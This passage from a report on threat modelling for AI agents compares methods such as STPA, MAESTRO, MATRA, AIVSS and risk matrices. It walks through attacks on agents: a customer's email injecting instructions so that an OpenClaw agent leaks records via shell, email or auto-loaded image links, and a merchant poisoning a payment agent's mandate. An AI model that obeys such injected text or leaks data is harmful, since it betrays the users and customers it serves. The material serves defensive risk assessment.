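The agencies name one technique, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and its security version, STPA-Sec. They argue that an agent's risks often come from interactions between parts that each work properly, so inspecting the parts one by one can miss them. An analyst using STPA looks at the commands that pass between parts of a system and asks when each would be dangerous. In the shop, "send this reply" is dangerous if the reply contains a record belonging to anyone other than the person who wrote in. The analyst asks the same question whether the cause is an attacker or a model's mistake, so STPA also covers harm that involves no attacker, which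 STRIDE users might overlook.

The agencies are much firmer that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The shop's assistant handles customers' addresses and sends replies without a person checking them, so its work would be hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive. A careful threat model would not change that, although restricting the database account would help.

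The agencies also warn that the available lists may omit some attacks specific to agents, because ATLAS and OWASP's earlier Top 10 concentrate on weaknesses of language models. The agencies' reading list does include OWASP's newer Top 10 for agents.

### Objections to the new methods

The most serious objection to these methods is the lack of independent evidence that they work. Huang illustrates MAESTRO with invented scenarios, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to a system themselves. MATRA, discussed below, also comes with a worked example. These examples show that a method can produce a sensible result when its inventors use it. But the inventors choose the system and know which threats they hope to find, so the examples can't show whether an ordinary engineer would find more threats with the method than without it.

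OWASP (2025) reports that companies including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to its list of agent threats or build it into their products. Like STRIDE's years of popularity, this adoption suggests that practitioners find the method convenient, but it doesn't show that the method is effective.

A second problem is that threat lists go out of date. The MAESTRO playbook uses OWASP threats T1 to T15, but the December 2025 edition of the OWASP list also includes T16, on the protocols agents use to communicate, and T17, on supply chains. The playbook covers both subjects elsewhere, so its users lose little, but an organisation that had copied only the 15 threats into its own form might overlook them.

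Long lists can also make important threats hard to find. Seven of MAESTRO's 50 layer threats concern AI agents that do security work, and others concern marketplaces where people buy and sell agents. The shop has neither. Suppose it faces ten real threats, and an assessor reports all 55 entries, eight of which are real. Recall is 80%, but precision is only about 15%, and the owner has to find the over-privileged database account among 47 false alarms.

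The workload also grows quickly. Checking 55 entries for each of 200 agents means 11,000 judgements, which would take more than 900 hours at five minutes each. This is one reason people are building automated tools such as ASTRIDE.

Defenders of shared lists can reply that a list makes omissions visible. Only two of the 12 medical device experts in Thompson and colleagues' study considered attacks on many patients at once. Nobody could tell from the other ten experts' notes that this threat was missing. If they had filled in a list with a line for such attacks, a reviewer could have noticed the blank and asked about it. The owner of a shared list can also add a new threat once for everyone, as OWASP has done, whereas experts relying on memory must each learn of it separately.

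This is a good answer for threats already listed, but it doesn't help with threats nobody has thought of, and an assessor with a complete-looking form may be less inclined to search for them. The length is easier to deal with, because OWASP's opening questions let an assessor discard whole groups of threats. The assessor can record the reasons so that someone checks them again when the agent changes. An organisation could sensibly use the shortened list and ask an experienced person what is missing from it.

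### Which threats researchers have tested

A list of threats usually gives each one the same space, whether researchers have demonstrated it many times or only imagined it. The September 2026 survey by Baek and colleagues helps to distinguish demonstrated threats from imagined ones. They reviewed 66 studies, sorted the threats into 32 families, and then looked closely at 22 studies in which researchers had carried out attacks and released some of their materials, such as code or malicious prompts.

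These 22 studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety rules), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. The survey also covers 11 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, and gives a sense of how much testing some threats have had:

| Threat | Test | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data from a tool | AgentDojo | 97 tasks and 629 security cases |
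| Malicious descriptions of tools | MCPTox | 1,348 cases using 353 real tools |
| Attacks over long interactions, including poisoned memory | AgentLAB | 644 cases in 28 environments |
| Attacks on groups of cooperating agents | TAMAS | 300 attack tasks |

The shop's main threat is in the first row, so its owner can be confident that the problem is real. Attacks that persist from one session to the next and failures of human oversight have had less attention. The researchers' summary of the 22 studies lists no attacks on a person who approves an agent's actions. This omission is worrying because both Meta's Rule of Two and the government guidance rely on human approval for agents that would otherwise be too dangerous.

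Threats that are tested less often are not necessarily less dangerous. A threat may be absent from the counts because it is difficult to study, or because the study that tested it released no materials and so didn't qualify. Baek and colleagues stress that their counts describe the studies they selected, not the whole field.

The evidence on controls is thinner than the evidence on attacks. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and the survey doesn't treat those tests as proof that a defence would stop an attacker who adapted to it. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a control has been shown to work just because a guide lists it beside a threat.

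Security risks can also depend on how a system's agents are arranged. In one study, agents that passed messages along a chain were particularly vulnerable to an attacker who altered the messages. In another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private information. The studies measured different risks, so a list that simply called chains "safe" or "unsafe" would be misleading.

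Baek and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a "successful attack": one that changes what the model writes, one that changes what the agent decides to do, and one that causes verifiable harm. In the shop, these might be a draft that mentions another customer, a query for that customer's record, and a reply that gives a stranger the address. A test that counts the first as a success will produce a higher success rate than one that counts only the third, although the shop owner mostly needs to know about the third.

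## A worked assessment of a personal AI agent

MATRA, a threat modelling method published in May 2026, includes rules for turning an analyst's judgements about an attack into a likelihood and then a risk score. The MATRA paper demonstrates the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a study of attacks on OpenClaw, describes it as the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026.

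The researchers invented the example but based it on OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. A solo developer runs an online booking service for businesses and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The developer sends it instructions, such as "check the latest sign-ups", through the messaging app Telegram. An email plugin lets it read and answer customers' support messages. It can also run shell commands, browse the web, edit files and query the live database without asking for confirmation. It does the same job as the online shop's assistant but has many more tools.

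### What MATRA takes from NIST

MATRA draws on NIST's guide to risk assessment (SP 800-30), which lets each organisation choose the level of detail, the factors to rate and the scale. NIST suggests basing the likelihood of an attack on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets, and the likelihood of an accident on historical records or other data. NIST also mentions attack trees as one of the more rigorous techniques.

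MATRA fixes most of these choices in advance. The analyst starts from the assets and the harm that could come to them, picks threat sources from NIST's list, and draws an attack tree for each harm. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and fixed tables combine the ratings into a score from 1 to 9. NIST calls this kind of scale semi-quantitative because the numbers have no meaning outside it. A risk of 9 is worse than a risk of 3, but not necessarily three times as likely or harmful.

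### Analysing the system and the possible harm

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram. In this example, a gateway program sits between the messaging channels, the language model and the tools. OpenClaw can run some of its tools in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The sandbox is off by default, and when it is on, it contains only the shell commands and file operations. The browser and the messaging tool run outside it.

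The researchers list seven assets:

- the keys that give access to other services;
- the messaging accounts;
- the files in the agent's workspace;
- its memory and past conversations;
- the agent program itself;
- the database;
- the people who use the booking service.

The users are on the list because they trust messages from the developer, so an attacker who controlled the agent could trick them into giving up their passwords.

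Business stakeholders next rate how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do to each asset. For confidentiality and integrity, they rate losses caused by attackers separately from accidental losses. The researchers derive nine scenarios from these ratings, and eight of them have a high impact. The ranking in this example therefore depends almost entirely on likelihood.

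The researchers assign a high impact rating to an attacker tampering with the workspace files, which include the service's source code and deployment scripts. But the only scenario about the workspace concerns leaks, so the assessment omits tampering at this stage.

The analyst also decides who or what could cause each harm, leaving out anyone with no credible motive or no way to gain access. The researchers choose a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with capability between those two levels, and accidents. They consider the customer the most realistic attacker because any customer can email the agent.

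### Building the attack tree

Below each harm, the tree has three levels. For the theft of customer data, they are:

1. **Objectives.** The attacker must redirect the model and must also get the data out.
2. **Techniques.** These are general ways to achieve an objective. For example, prompt injection can redirect the model.
3. **Attack vectors.** These are the concrete routes available in this system, such as a support email that contains an instruction.

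Analysts can take techniques from catalogues such as OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS. Real incidents can also show which techniques matter. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE mapped OpenClaw incidents to its catalogue and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The analyst then has to work out which vectors the system being assessed allows.

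Data can leave this system in at least three ways. The agent can run a shell command that contacts an outside computer, send a message such as an email, or put the data into the address of an image or link in its Telegram reply. Telegram loads images automatically, so an image can send the data out without anyone clicking on it.

### Calculating the risk of stolen customer data

The analyst rates each vector in two steps. The first compares the attacker's capability with the skill the vector requires. A customer with low capability is a high fit for a vector that needs little skill, a moderate fit for one that needs moderate skill, and a low fit for one that needs a lot. The second step is to judge how likely the vector is to succeed despite the controls in place. A table combines the two:

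| Attacker's fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

For example, if planting an instruction in an email takes little skill and nothing blocks it, the customer's fit, the chance of success and the vector's likelihood are all high.

The analyst then takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because the attacker needs only one route that works. The analyst uses the lower of these two likelihoods for the whole attack, because the attacker needs to achieve both objectives. Finally, the analyst combines this likelihood with the impact using MATRA's risk matrix, which gives the same scores as counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, then multiplying.

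| Configuration | Redirecting the model | Getting the data out | Overall likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, plus an email allow-list and output sanitisation | High | Low | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox stops shell commands from contacting outside computers, but emails and images can still carry data out, so the highest likelihood in that column doesn't change. An allow-list restricts the agent's emails to approved addresses. Output sanitisation strips the agent's replies of images and links that could carry data out. The risk falls only when controls cover the remaining routes.

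No control in the table lowers the likelihood that an attacker redirects the model. The researchers assume that prompt injection can't be eliminated, so all of the improvement comes from limiting what an attacker can do with it.

The score of 3 depends on how the developer sets up these controls. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and the agent's job includes replying to customers, so an allow-list that contains every customer's address would include the attacker's. The developer would have to leave customers off the list and approve replies to them, or check the content of those replies in some other way.

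The browser also needs attention, because it runs outside the sandbox and a web address can carry data. Using an email allow-list and cleaning Telegram replies may not stop the agent from opening an attacker's page. If the browser can still open any address, the risk could return to 9 under MATRA's rules.

### Calculating the risk of an accident

The same database is at risk even without an attacker. In the researchers' example, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment program tries to issue refunds, and the revenue figures are wrong.

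This harm, too, occurs only if two things happen. The model must write a wrong command, and the database must carry it out, which it would not do if the command had a syntax error. No attacker is involved, so the analyst rates how likely the model is to write a wrong command instead of rating an attacker's capability. The researchers rate this likelihood as moderate, which caps the rating for that half of the tree. They rate the other half high because the agent can change anything in the database.

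The lower of the two ratings is moderate, and combined with a high impact it gives a risk of 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, the chance that the database carries out the command falls to low, and the risk falls to 3.

The drawback of the read-only account is that the agent can no longer cancel the bookings it was supposed to cancel. The researchers also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it. The read-only account only helps if the agent has no other way to change the database. The workspace in this example contains a file with the live database's credentials, so the developer would need to make sure the agent can't use them.

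Each control works against particular harms. A read-only account wouldn't stop a thief, who only needs to read the data, or a competitor whose web page gets the agent to run a query so demanding that the booking service goes down. The researchers score the risk of that overload at 9, falling to 3 with limits on the length, resource use and number of queries. The sandbox doesn't help against the overload or the accidental update, because the agent still has to reach the database to do its work.

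### Where the analyst's judgement enters

MATRA is a structured method, but people supply nearly everything that goes into the calculation.

| Step | What MATRA fixes | What someone has to judge in this example |
|---|---|---|
| System analysis | The analyst draws a diagram and lists the assets | What counts as an asset, and which tools run outside the sandbox |
| Impact assessment | Stakeholders rate three kinds of harm to each asset | How bad corrupted bookings would be, and which harms become scenarios |
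| Threat sources | The analyst chooses from a standard list | Whether a customer would attack, and how capable that customer is |
| Attack tree | The tree has objectives, techniques and vectors | Which techniques and vectors belong in it |
| Vector ratings | Tables combine the ratings | How much skill each vector needs, how well each control works, and how often the model makes mistakes |
| Risk score | The analyst takes the highest, then the lowest, then uses the matrix | Nothing further |

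The recalculations below change one judgement at a time to show which ones affect the result. They apply MATRA's tables but are not part of the published example.

If the analyst assumed that the sandbox contains all of the agent's tools, the tree would show shell commands as the only way to get data out. With the sandbox on, that route has a low likelihood, so the overall likelihood would be low and the risk would be 3 instead of 9. The developer would see the same score as for a system with all the controls in place, although a customer could still steal the data by email.

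The score of 3 also depends on the analyst's judgement of skill. A blocked route counts as low only if it takes at least moderate skill for this customer. If the analyst thinks it takes little skill, the table gives moderate and the risk is 6. Both scores are too low because the tree is missing two kinds of route.

The risk score for the accident is sensitive to the impact rating. In their table of harms, the researchers rate accidental corruption of the database as moderate and deliberate corruption as high. But their calculation for the accident uses high, the highest rating across threat sources. Using the moderate rating instead lowers the risk from 6 to 4, or from 3 to 2 with the read-only account.

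Either rating is defensible. The moderate rating was made specifically for accidents, but false cancellations and mistaken refunds sound worse than moderate for a one-person business. MATRA labels a 6 as high risk and a 4 as moderate, so an owner who fixes only high risks would add the read-only account only if the risk scored 6.

The likelihood of a mistake by the model matters even more. The default risk is 3 if the analyst rates this likelihood low and 9 if the analyst rates it high. NIST advises assessors to tie likelihoods to a period of time. Suppose the agent makes ten database updates a week and gets one in 500 seriously wrong. Any single update is very unlikely to go seriously wrong, but the chance of at least one serious mistake in a year is about 65%. Two analysts who agree on the error rate could therefore choose different ratings if one is thinking of a single update and the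 other of a year.

Some disagreements over ratings do not change the resulting risk score. The *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* section of the OpenClaw developers' own threat model rates the remaining risk from unauthorised messages as medium, because OpenClaw checks outgoing messages but an attacker might bypass the check. MATRA gives messages a high chance of success. These ratings measure slightly different things, but even if an analyst lowered the email route to moderate, the risk of data theft would still be 9 as long as the image route stayed high.

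### Comparing the attack tree with a rule of thumb

Willison's lethal trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The agent has all three, since it can query customers' records, reads their emails and can send messages. An assessor can therefore see the data-theft risk almost at once, without a diagram or ratings, and the advice to remove one of the three is sound.

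The trifecta is less helpful to a developer who wants to keep all three capabilities and needs to know which controls to add. MATRA shows that the sandbox leaves the score at 9 and identifies the routes that remain open. It also covers harms that the trifecta was not meant to catch.

| Situation | Lethal trifecta | MATRA |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data, default settings | Fails | 9 |
| The same, with the sandbox | Fails, if the assessor knows about the other routes | 9 |
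| The same, with the email allow-list and output sanitisation as well | Depends on whether any remaining route could carry data to a thief | 3 |
| A web page makes the agent overload the database | Not covered | 9, or 3 with limits on queries |
| The agent cancels the wrong bookings | Not covered | 6, or 3 with a read-only account |

An assessor who wrongly believed that the sandbox closed every route out would get a wrong result from either approach. With the trifecta, the agent would seem to lack the third property and would pass. With MATRA, it would score 3. But a reviewer could see from the attack tree, as from a shared threat list, that email and images were missing, and could not see this from a bare "pass".

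The rule of thumb could also have prevented the mistake, because an analyst who remembered Willison's warning about images and links would have had good reason to look for both before finishing the tree. Starting with the trifecta and drawing a tree only for agents that fail it would save time but miss agents whose main danger is an accident.

### Limits of the method and the example

The researchers acknowledge that an attack tree can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues allow, but argue that it makes gaps easier to repair. If someone discovers a new way to get data out of Telegram, the analyst can add it under that objective and see which scenarios it affects.

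They also acknowledge that the likelihoods rely on expert judgement. To address this, they use only three levels and record a rating for each part of the tree, so that others can check the ratings. Recording the reasons as well would help, and NIST recommends this to make ratings more repeatable. But a coarse scale can make a small disagreement look large, since moving one rating by one level changed the accident's score from 6 to 3 or 9.

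The rule for combining likelihoods takes the highest across routes, which can underestimate the risk when an attacker has several routes that are moderately likely to work. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 66%, but the rule gives 30%. Taking the lowest across objectives can overestimate the risk. If two independent objectives each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 25%, but the rule gives 50%.

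MATRA's example involves a single agent, and the researchers say the method may need extensions to show how an attack spreads within groups of agents. They also leave out threats specific to privacy, which need a separate method. For example, a booking service could keep more personal data than it needs, which is a privacy threat even if nobody steals the data.

The fall from 9 to 3 also comes from the researchers' own ratings and is not a measured fall in successful attacks.

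They suggest using attack tests or records from running systems to improve the likelihood estimates. Some of this data now exists for OpenClaw. *Your Agent, Their Asset* reports 88 attack cases on a live copy, using four language models, and finds that no defence it tested fully eliminated the risk. An analyst could use such results to judge how likely an injected instruction is to work on a similar model with similar tools, but not how likely a customer is to try one.

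## Scoring rubrics and rule-based checks

MATRA's tables fix how ratings combine, but an analyst can still rate the same control weak one month and adequate the next. A scoring rubric is meant to make the ratings themselves repeatable by describing each level in enough detail that different people choose the same one. Rule-based checks go further by calculating a result from evidence that anyone can inspect, such as a configuration file.

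### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS, the rubric for ordinary software flaws. The assessor first answers the 11 base questions in CVSS 4.0. This version replaces the Scope question, which confused many raters in Wunder and colleagues' survey, with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. The ratings for other systems matter for agents because an attacker who controls an agent can often reach other systems through its tools.

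The assessor then scores ten factors that could make a flaw more dangerous in an agent, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. For autonomy, an agent scores 0 if a person approves everything it does and 1 if it acts alone in a live or critical system. The online shop's assistant sends replies without a person approving them, so it scores 1. For tools, an agent scores 0 if its tools are read-only and 0.5 if they can read and write but are tightly restricted. The assistant can only read the database, but it also sends email, and assessors could disagree about whether sending email counts as writing.

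*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses version 0.5 of AIVSS to score threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay for things on a user's behalf. The user's permission is recorded in a signed "mandate", and any later change invalidates the signature. But an attacker can influence what the agent writes in the mandate before anyone signs it. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50, and a dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that checkout may need up to $80. If the agent accepts this and the user approves the higher limit, the merchant can charge $80 with a valid signature.

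Aviv and colleagues call the planting of such text "pre-signing context poisoning". Its CVSS score is 8.3, because an attacker needs no account, can act from anywhere and could seriously corrupt the transaction. They scored the ten factors as follows:

| Score | Factors | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpredictable behaviour, goal-driven planning, awareness of context, opacity | 4 |
| 0.5 | Autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents | 2.5 |
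| 0 | Self-modification | 0 |

Version 0.5 averages the CVSS score with the factor total, then multiplies by two adjustments:

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor total) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

The score here is (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 × 1 = 7.2. The 0.97 is for an attack that researchers have demonstrated but nobody is known to have used, and the 1 means the score isn't reduced for any controls. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS, so 7.2 is high. Scoring any one factor half a point lower would have given 6.9, which is medium.

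OWASP has since changed the formula. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the newer version in March. It treats the CVSS score as a minimum and uses the factors to fill part of the gap between that score and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor total ÷ 10 × threat maturity) × mitigation

The table applies both formulas to two of the payment threats. The second threat is a replay attack, in which several agents reuse one payment authorisation. The last column is approximate because version 0.8 also replaces the planning factor with one for reliance on natural language.

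| Threat | CVSS | Factor total | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (high) | 9.4 (critical) |
| Replay across several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (medium) | 9.4 (critical) |

The replay attack moves up two bands under the new formula, although the attack itself is unchanged. The old formula was clearly faulty because averaging could make a flaw look less severe. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agentic factors would have scored 4.9.

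The new formula, by contrast, tends to produce high scores. It rates seven of OWASP's ten worked examples as critical and the other three as high. High scores are unsurprising here, because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate the main risks of agents. But OWASP also tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the seven critical examples are tied.

One of the other three is an assistant that an attacker gradually steers into giving inaccurate answers. It scores only 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its memory or autonomy, because patching the original flaw would barely lower the score. This advice is sensible for many agents, but the size of the increase from CVSS to AIVSS depends on giving all ten factors equal weight, and OWASP reports no incident data to support those weights. OWASP describes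 the formula's one-third limit on credit for strong controls as provisional until organisations report how well their controls work.

### Eight raters and 25 payment threats

Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to the payment protocol, and one person scored them all. They then recruited eight participants, half from universities and half from industry, to see whether other people would reach the same severity bands. Each participant practised on two examples before rating 15 threats. The researchers did the arithmetic, so any disagreement came from the ratings.

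The test covered 25 threats. All eight participants rated the same five. The other 20 were split into two batches of ten, and four participants rated each batch. Of the 120 ratings, 111 (92.5%) led to the same band as the original rater's score.

| Agreement on severity bands | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
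| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |

An uneven spread of ratings could explain some of the exact agreement. Aviv and colleagues don't list the bands of the 25 threats, but only eight of the full 48 were rated high and none is listed as critical, so at least 17 of the 25 must have been medium or lower.

If all the ratings fell in two neighbouring bands, the published exact agreement of 0.923 and alpha of about 0.80 would fit a split of roughly three to one. Two people assigning bands at random in those proportions would agree about 62% of the time. So the uneven spread probably raised the raw agreement, but the raters still agreed much more often than they would have by chance.

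Alpha is the more informative of the two corrected figures, because AC2 tends to stay high when the spread is uneven. The researchers set both to treat a one-band difference as a small error. Alpha's wide interval reflects the small sample of 25 threats. As the researchers had predicted, the lower end of the AC2 interval was at least 0.61. But they took that threshold from a convention for interpreting kappa, and acknowledge that nobody has validated it for this form of AC2.

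The agreement is much better than in the CVSS studies, partly because the bands are wide. In version 0.5, moving one factor by half a point changes the score by about 0.24, while the medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9. Two raters could disagree about several factors and still reach the same band. The published figures only measure agreement on bands, so they don't show how often raters gave the same answers to the 21 underlying questions.

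The rubric also settled some likely disputes beforehand. For example, an unauthorised payment counted as harm to integrity, and unpredictability counted only if a language model's decision helped the attack succeed. These rules and the practice examples probably helped, but no group worked without them for comparison. Wunder and colleagues had also deliberately chosen contentious flaws.

None of this shows that the bands are right, because the original rater's scores are not known to be correct. The researchers built working attacks for all eight high-rated threats on their own test system, which is good evidence that the attacks are possible. To support the ranking, they would also have needed to show that the lower-rated threats were harder to carry out or did less damage.

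### Rules that start from evidence

A team at the University of Southampton tried to remove more of the assessor's discretion. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, set out rules that a program can run (their first author is not the Huang who designed MAESTRO). An assessment has four steps:

1. For each security control, such as a limit on how many requests a user can send, the assessor opens a specified set of files and scores what is there from 0 to 3. For request limits, 0 means none and 3 means a limit that adapts to how people use the system.
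2. The program calculates the strength of each mitigation in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. It takes the weakest of the mandatory controls and the strongest of the alternatives, then uses the lower of those two scores.
3. The program gives each attack technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3. If any core mitigation is missing, feasibility is 3.
4. The system's owner supplies a separate impact level from 0 to 3.

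Suppose that a mitigation for the shop requires access control, plus either request limits or abuse detection. If access control scores 2, request limits 1 and abuse detection 0, the mitigation's strength is 1. If it is the only mitigation that applies to a technique, that technique's feasibility is 2. Raising the score for request limits to 3 increases the mitigation's strength to 2 and reduces the technique's feasibility to 1. Better abuse detection would then make no difference, because the access control score now limits the mitigation's strength.

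The calculation is deterministic, so the same scores and rules always give the same result. The researchers also used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check 302 conditions. One group of checks confirmed that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. These checks rule out certain contradictions in the rules, but consistent rules can still be wrong about which controls stop an attack.

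People still make most of the important judgements. They choose the controls, write the scoring levels, link controls to mitigations and decide which mitigations are core. They also score every control and rate the impact. In the experiments, every technique had the same impact, so the results differed only because of feasibility.

To test the scoring step, two assessors independently rated 15 controls in each of two open-source projects for running AI models, KServe and vLLM. They had the same rubric, list of files and version of the code.

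| Agreement over 30 ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact | 60.0% |
| Within one level | 96.7% |
| Kappa, counting all disagreements equally | 0.41 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.58 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 |

The three kappas differ because the weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, and quadratic weights give the most. The assessors gave the same rating to 11 of the 15 controls for vLLM but only 7 for KServe. In half of these 18 exact matches, both assessors found no evidence of the control. Where at least one of them found some evidence, they agreed on 9 of 21 ratings.

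According to Huang and colleagues, the two assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a practice but no file proved that anyone enforced it. The largest disagreement was over KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. In both projects, they also disagreed about incident response and about whether the developers published checksums, which let users confirm that a download is genuine.

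The researchers may be too optimistic in arguing that such small differences are unlikely to have much effect on the results. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor scored the control 0 and the other didn't, and under the framework's rules a missing core mitigation gives an attack the highest feasibility. The researchers' policy was to keep the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous after a second look. However, the main results use the first assessor's score in all 30 cases, including five where the second assessor's was lower. The second look may have settled those five in the first assessor's favour, but the researchers didn't recalculate the results with the second assessor's scores.

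The choice of rules can matter more than any single score. When the researchers treated every linked control as mandatory, all 54 attack techniques received the highest feasibility rating in all five projects they examined. Strengthening eight controls then changed nothing, whereas under the original rules it reduced a combined index of feasibility and impact by 7% to 18%.

The framework responds slightly to real changes. When the researchers added a software inventory and an automatic code scanner to copies of KServe and vLLM, in each project one technique out of 54 dropped by one level.

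None of the five projects was an agent, and the tests used only the 15 of the framework's 62 controls that leave evidence in public code. The full list includes a control for filtering prompt injection, but the assessors didn't rate it. They might agree less about that control, because a file can show that a filter exists without showing how well it works.

Some checks need no human scoring. Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner, and one part of it uses fixed rules to look for weaknesses in code and settings. In five runs on their own test system, this part found the same 10 of 18 planted threats each time.

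### When a repeatable score gives the wrong order

A bad scale can also give repeatable results. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix of likelihood and impact can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, even when every rating is correct.

Suppose the shop uses MATRA's matrix, which in effect multiplies a likelihood level by an impact level, each scored from 1 to 3. The shop defines a moderate likelihood as a 10% to 50% chance per year and a moderate impact as a loss of $10,000 to $100,000.

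| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Average yearly loss | Ratings | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the customer list | 9% | $800,000 | $72,000 | Low, high | 3 |
| Mistaken refunds | 12% | $15,000 | $1,800 | Moderate, moderate | 4 |

The matrix ranks the refunds above the theft, although the theft's average yearly loss is 40 times as large. Two assessors would make the same error. It occurs because one level covers very different values, while a small difference near a boundary changes the level. Adding more levels would make such errors smaller but wouldn't remove them.

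Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent events tend to cause little harm and rare events cause a lot. In some such cases, choosing at random would be better than using the matrix. Attacks on AI agents may well fit this pattern, if strangers often try small tricks on them and only occasionally attempt a major theft.

Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), argue that organisations should replace such matrices with probabilities and sums of money. An expert might estimate a 5% chance that some customer data will be stolen in a year, and be 90% sure that the loss would be between $20,000 and $500,000. A program then simulates thousands of possible years and shows how often losses exceed any given amount. Under their skewed loss distribution, the median loss if the theft happens is $100,000, so the chance of losing more than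 that in a year is about 2.5%. They also recommend training experts to give calibrated estimates.

The usual reply is that security data are too weak for such numbers. Huang and colleagues deliberately avoid estimating how often attacks will happen, and say that a four-level scale "avoids unwarranted numerical precision". OWASP warns that the difference between scores of 9.4 and 9.7 has no practical meaning, and advises against averaging scores across findings. Its project team is also working on decision trees that would lead an assessor to an action instead of a number.

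Hubbard and Seiersen answer that weak data are a problem for a matrix too. Someone who picks "moderate" has still made an estimate, but nobody can see what it was. A wide numerical range shows the uncertainty more openly. This is a strong argument against the idea that words are safer than numbers. But the numbers may still be inaccurate, and simulating 10,000 years can make a guess about criminals look like a measurement.

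The precision the shop needs depends on the decision. Restricting the database account might take an hour, so it is worth doing whether the yearly chance of a theft is 2% or 20%. Paying someone $20,000 a year to approve every reply is harder to justify. With the range of losses above, a theft would cost about $160,000 on average, because a few very large losses pull the average up. Even if approving every reply prevented every theft, it would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of a theft was above 12.5%. On the shop's scale, 11% and 40% are both "moderate", so the owner can't use the rating alone to decide whether to hire someone.

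## Experiments and field trials of structured methods

MAESTRO and MATRA come with demonstrations by their inventors. A stronger test is to give a structured method to other people and check how many real threats they find. A few researchers have done this, mostly with STRIDE and mostly on ordinary software.

### How many threats people find with STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, was the first to measure the cost or effectiveness of STRIDE. In it, 57 students in the last year of a computer science master's degree used STRIDE to analyse a medium-sized distributed system, and the researchers counted valid threats per hour and incorrect threats. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, summarise the outcome as higher precision and recall with lower productivity. All the students used STRIDE, so the study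 can't show what they would have found without a method.

Two later experiments did compare groups, but again everyone used STRIDE. Some teams examined each element of the data flow diagram, while others examined each interaction between two elements, which in the online shop might be a customer's email arriving at the assistant. The first experiment had 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with 45 master's students, most of them new to threat modelling, in 22 teams. In both experiments, the teams drew a diagram of a home monitoring system, which lets people watch over their house remotely, and listed the threats to it.

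| Average per team | First experiment, by element | First experiment, by interaction | Replication, by element | Replication, by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The teams in the first experiment found more threats than those in the replication, probably because they were about twice as large and had about twice as long. Going element by element did slightly better in the first experiment and slightly worse in the replication, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent, to within half a correct threat per hour and five percentage points of precision. The data didn't support that either, so it remains unclear whether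 one variant is better.

The number of correct threats varied far more between teams than between variants. In each group of the replication, the best team found ten and the worst found none. The average team found fewer than six. Because teams varied so much and each group had only ten or twelve of them, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the variants only if that difference was at least about four correct threats per team.

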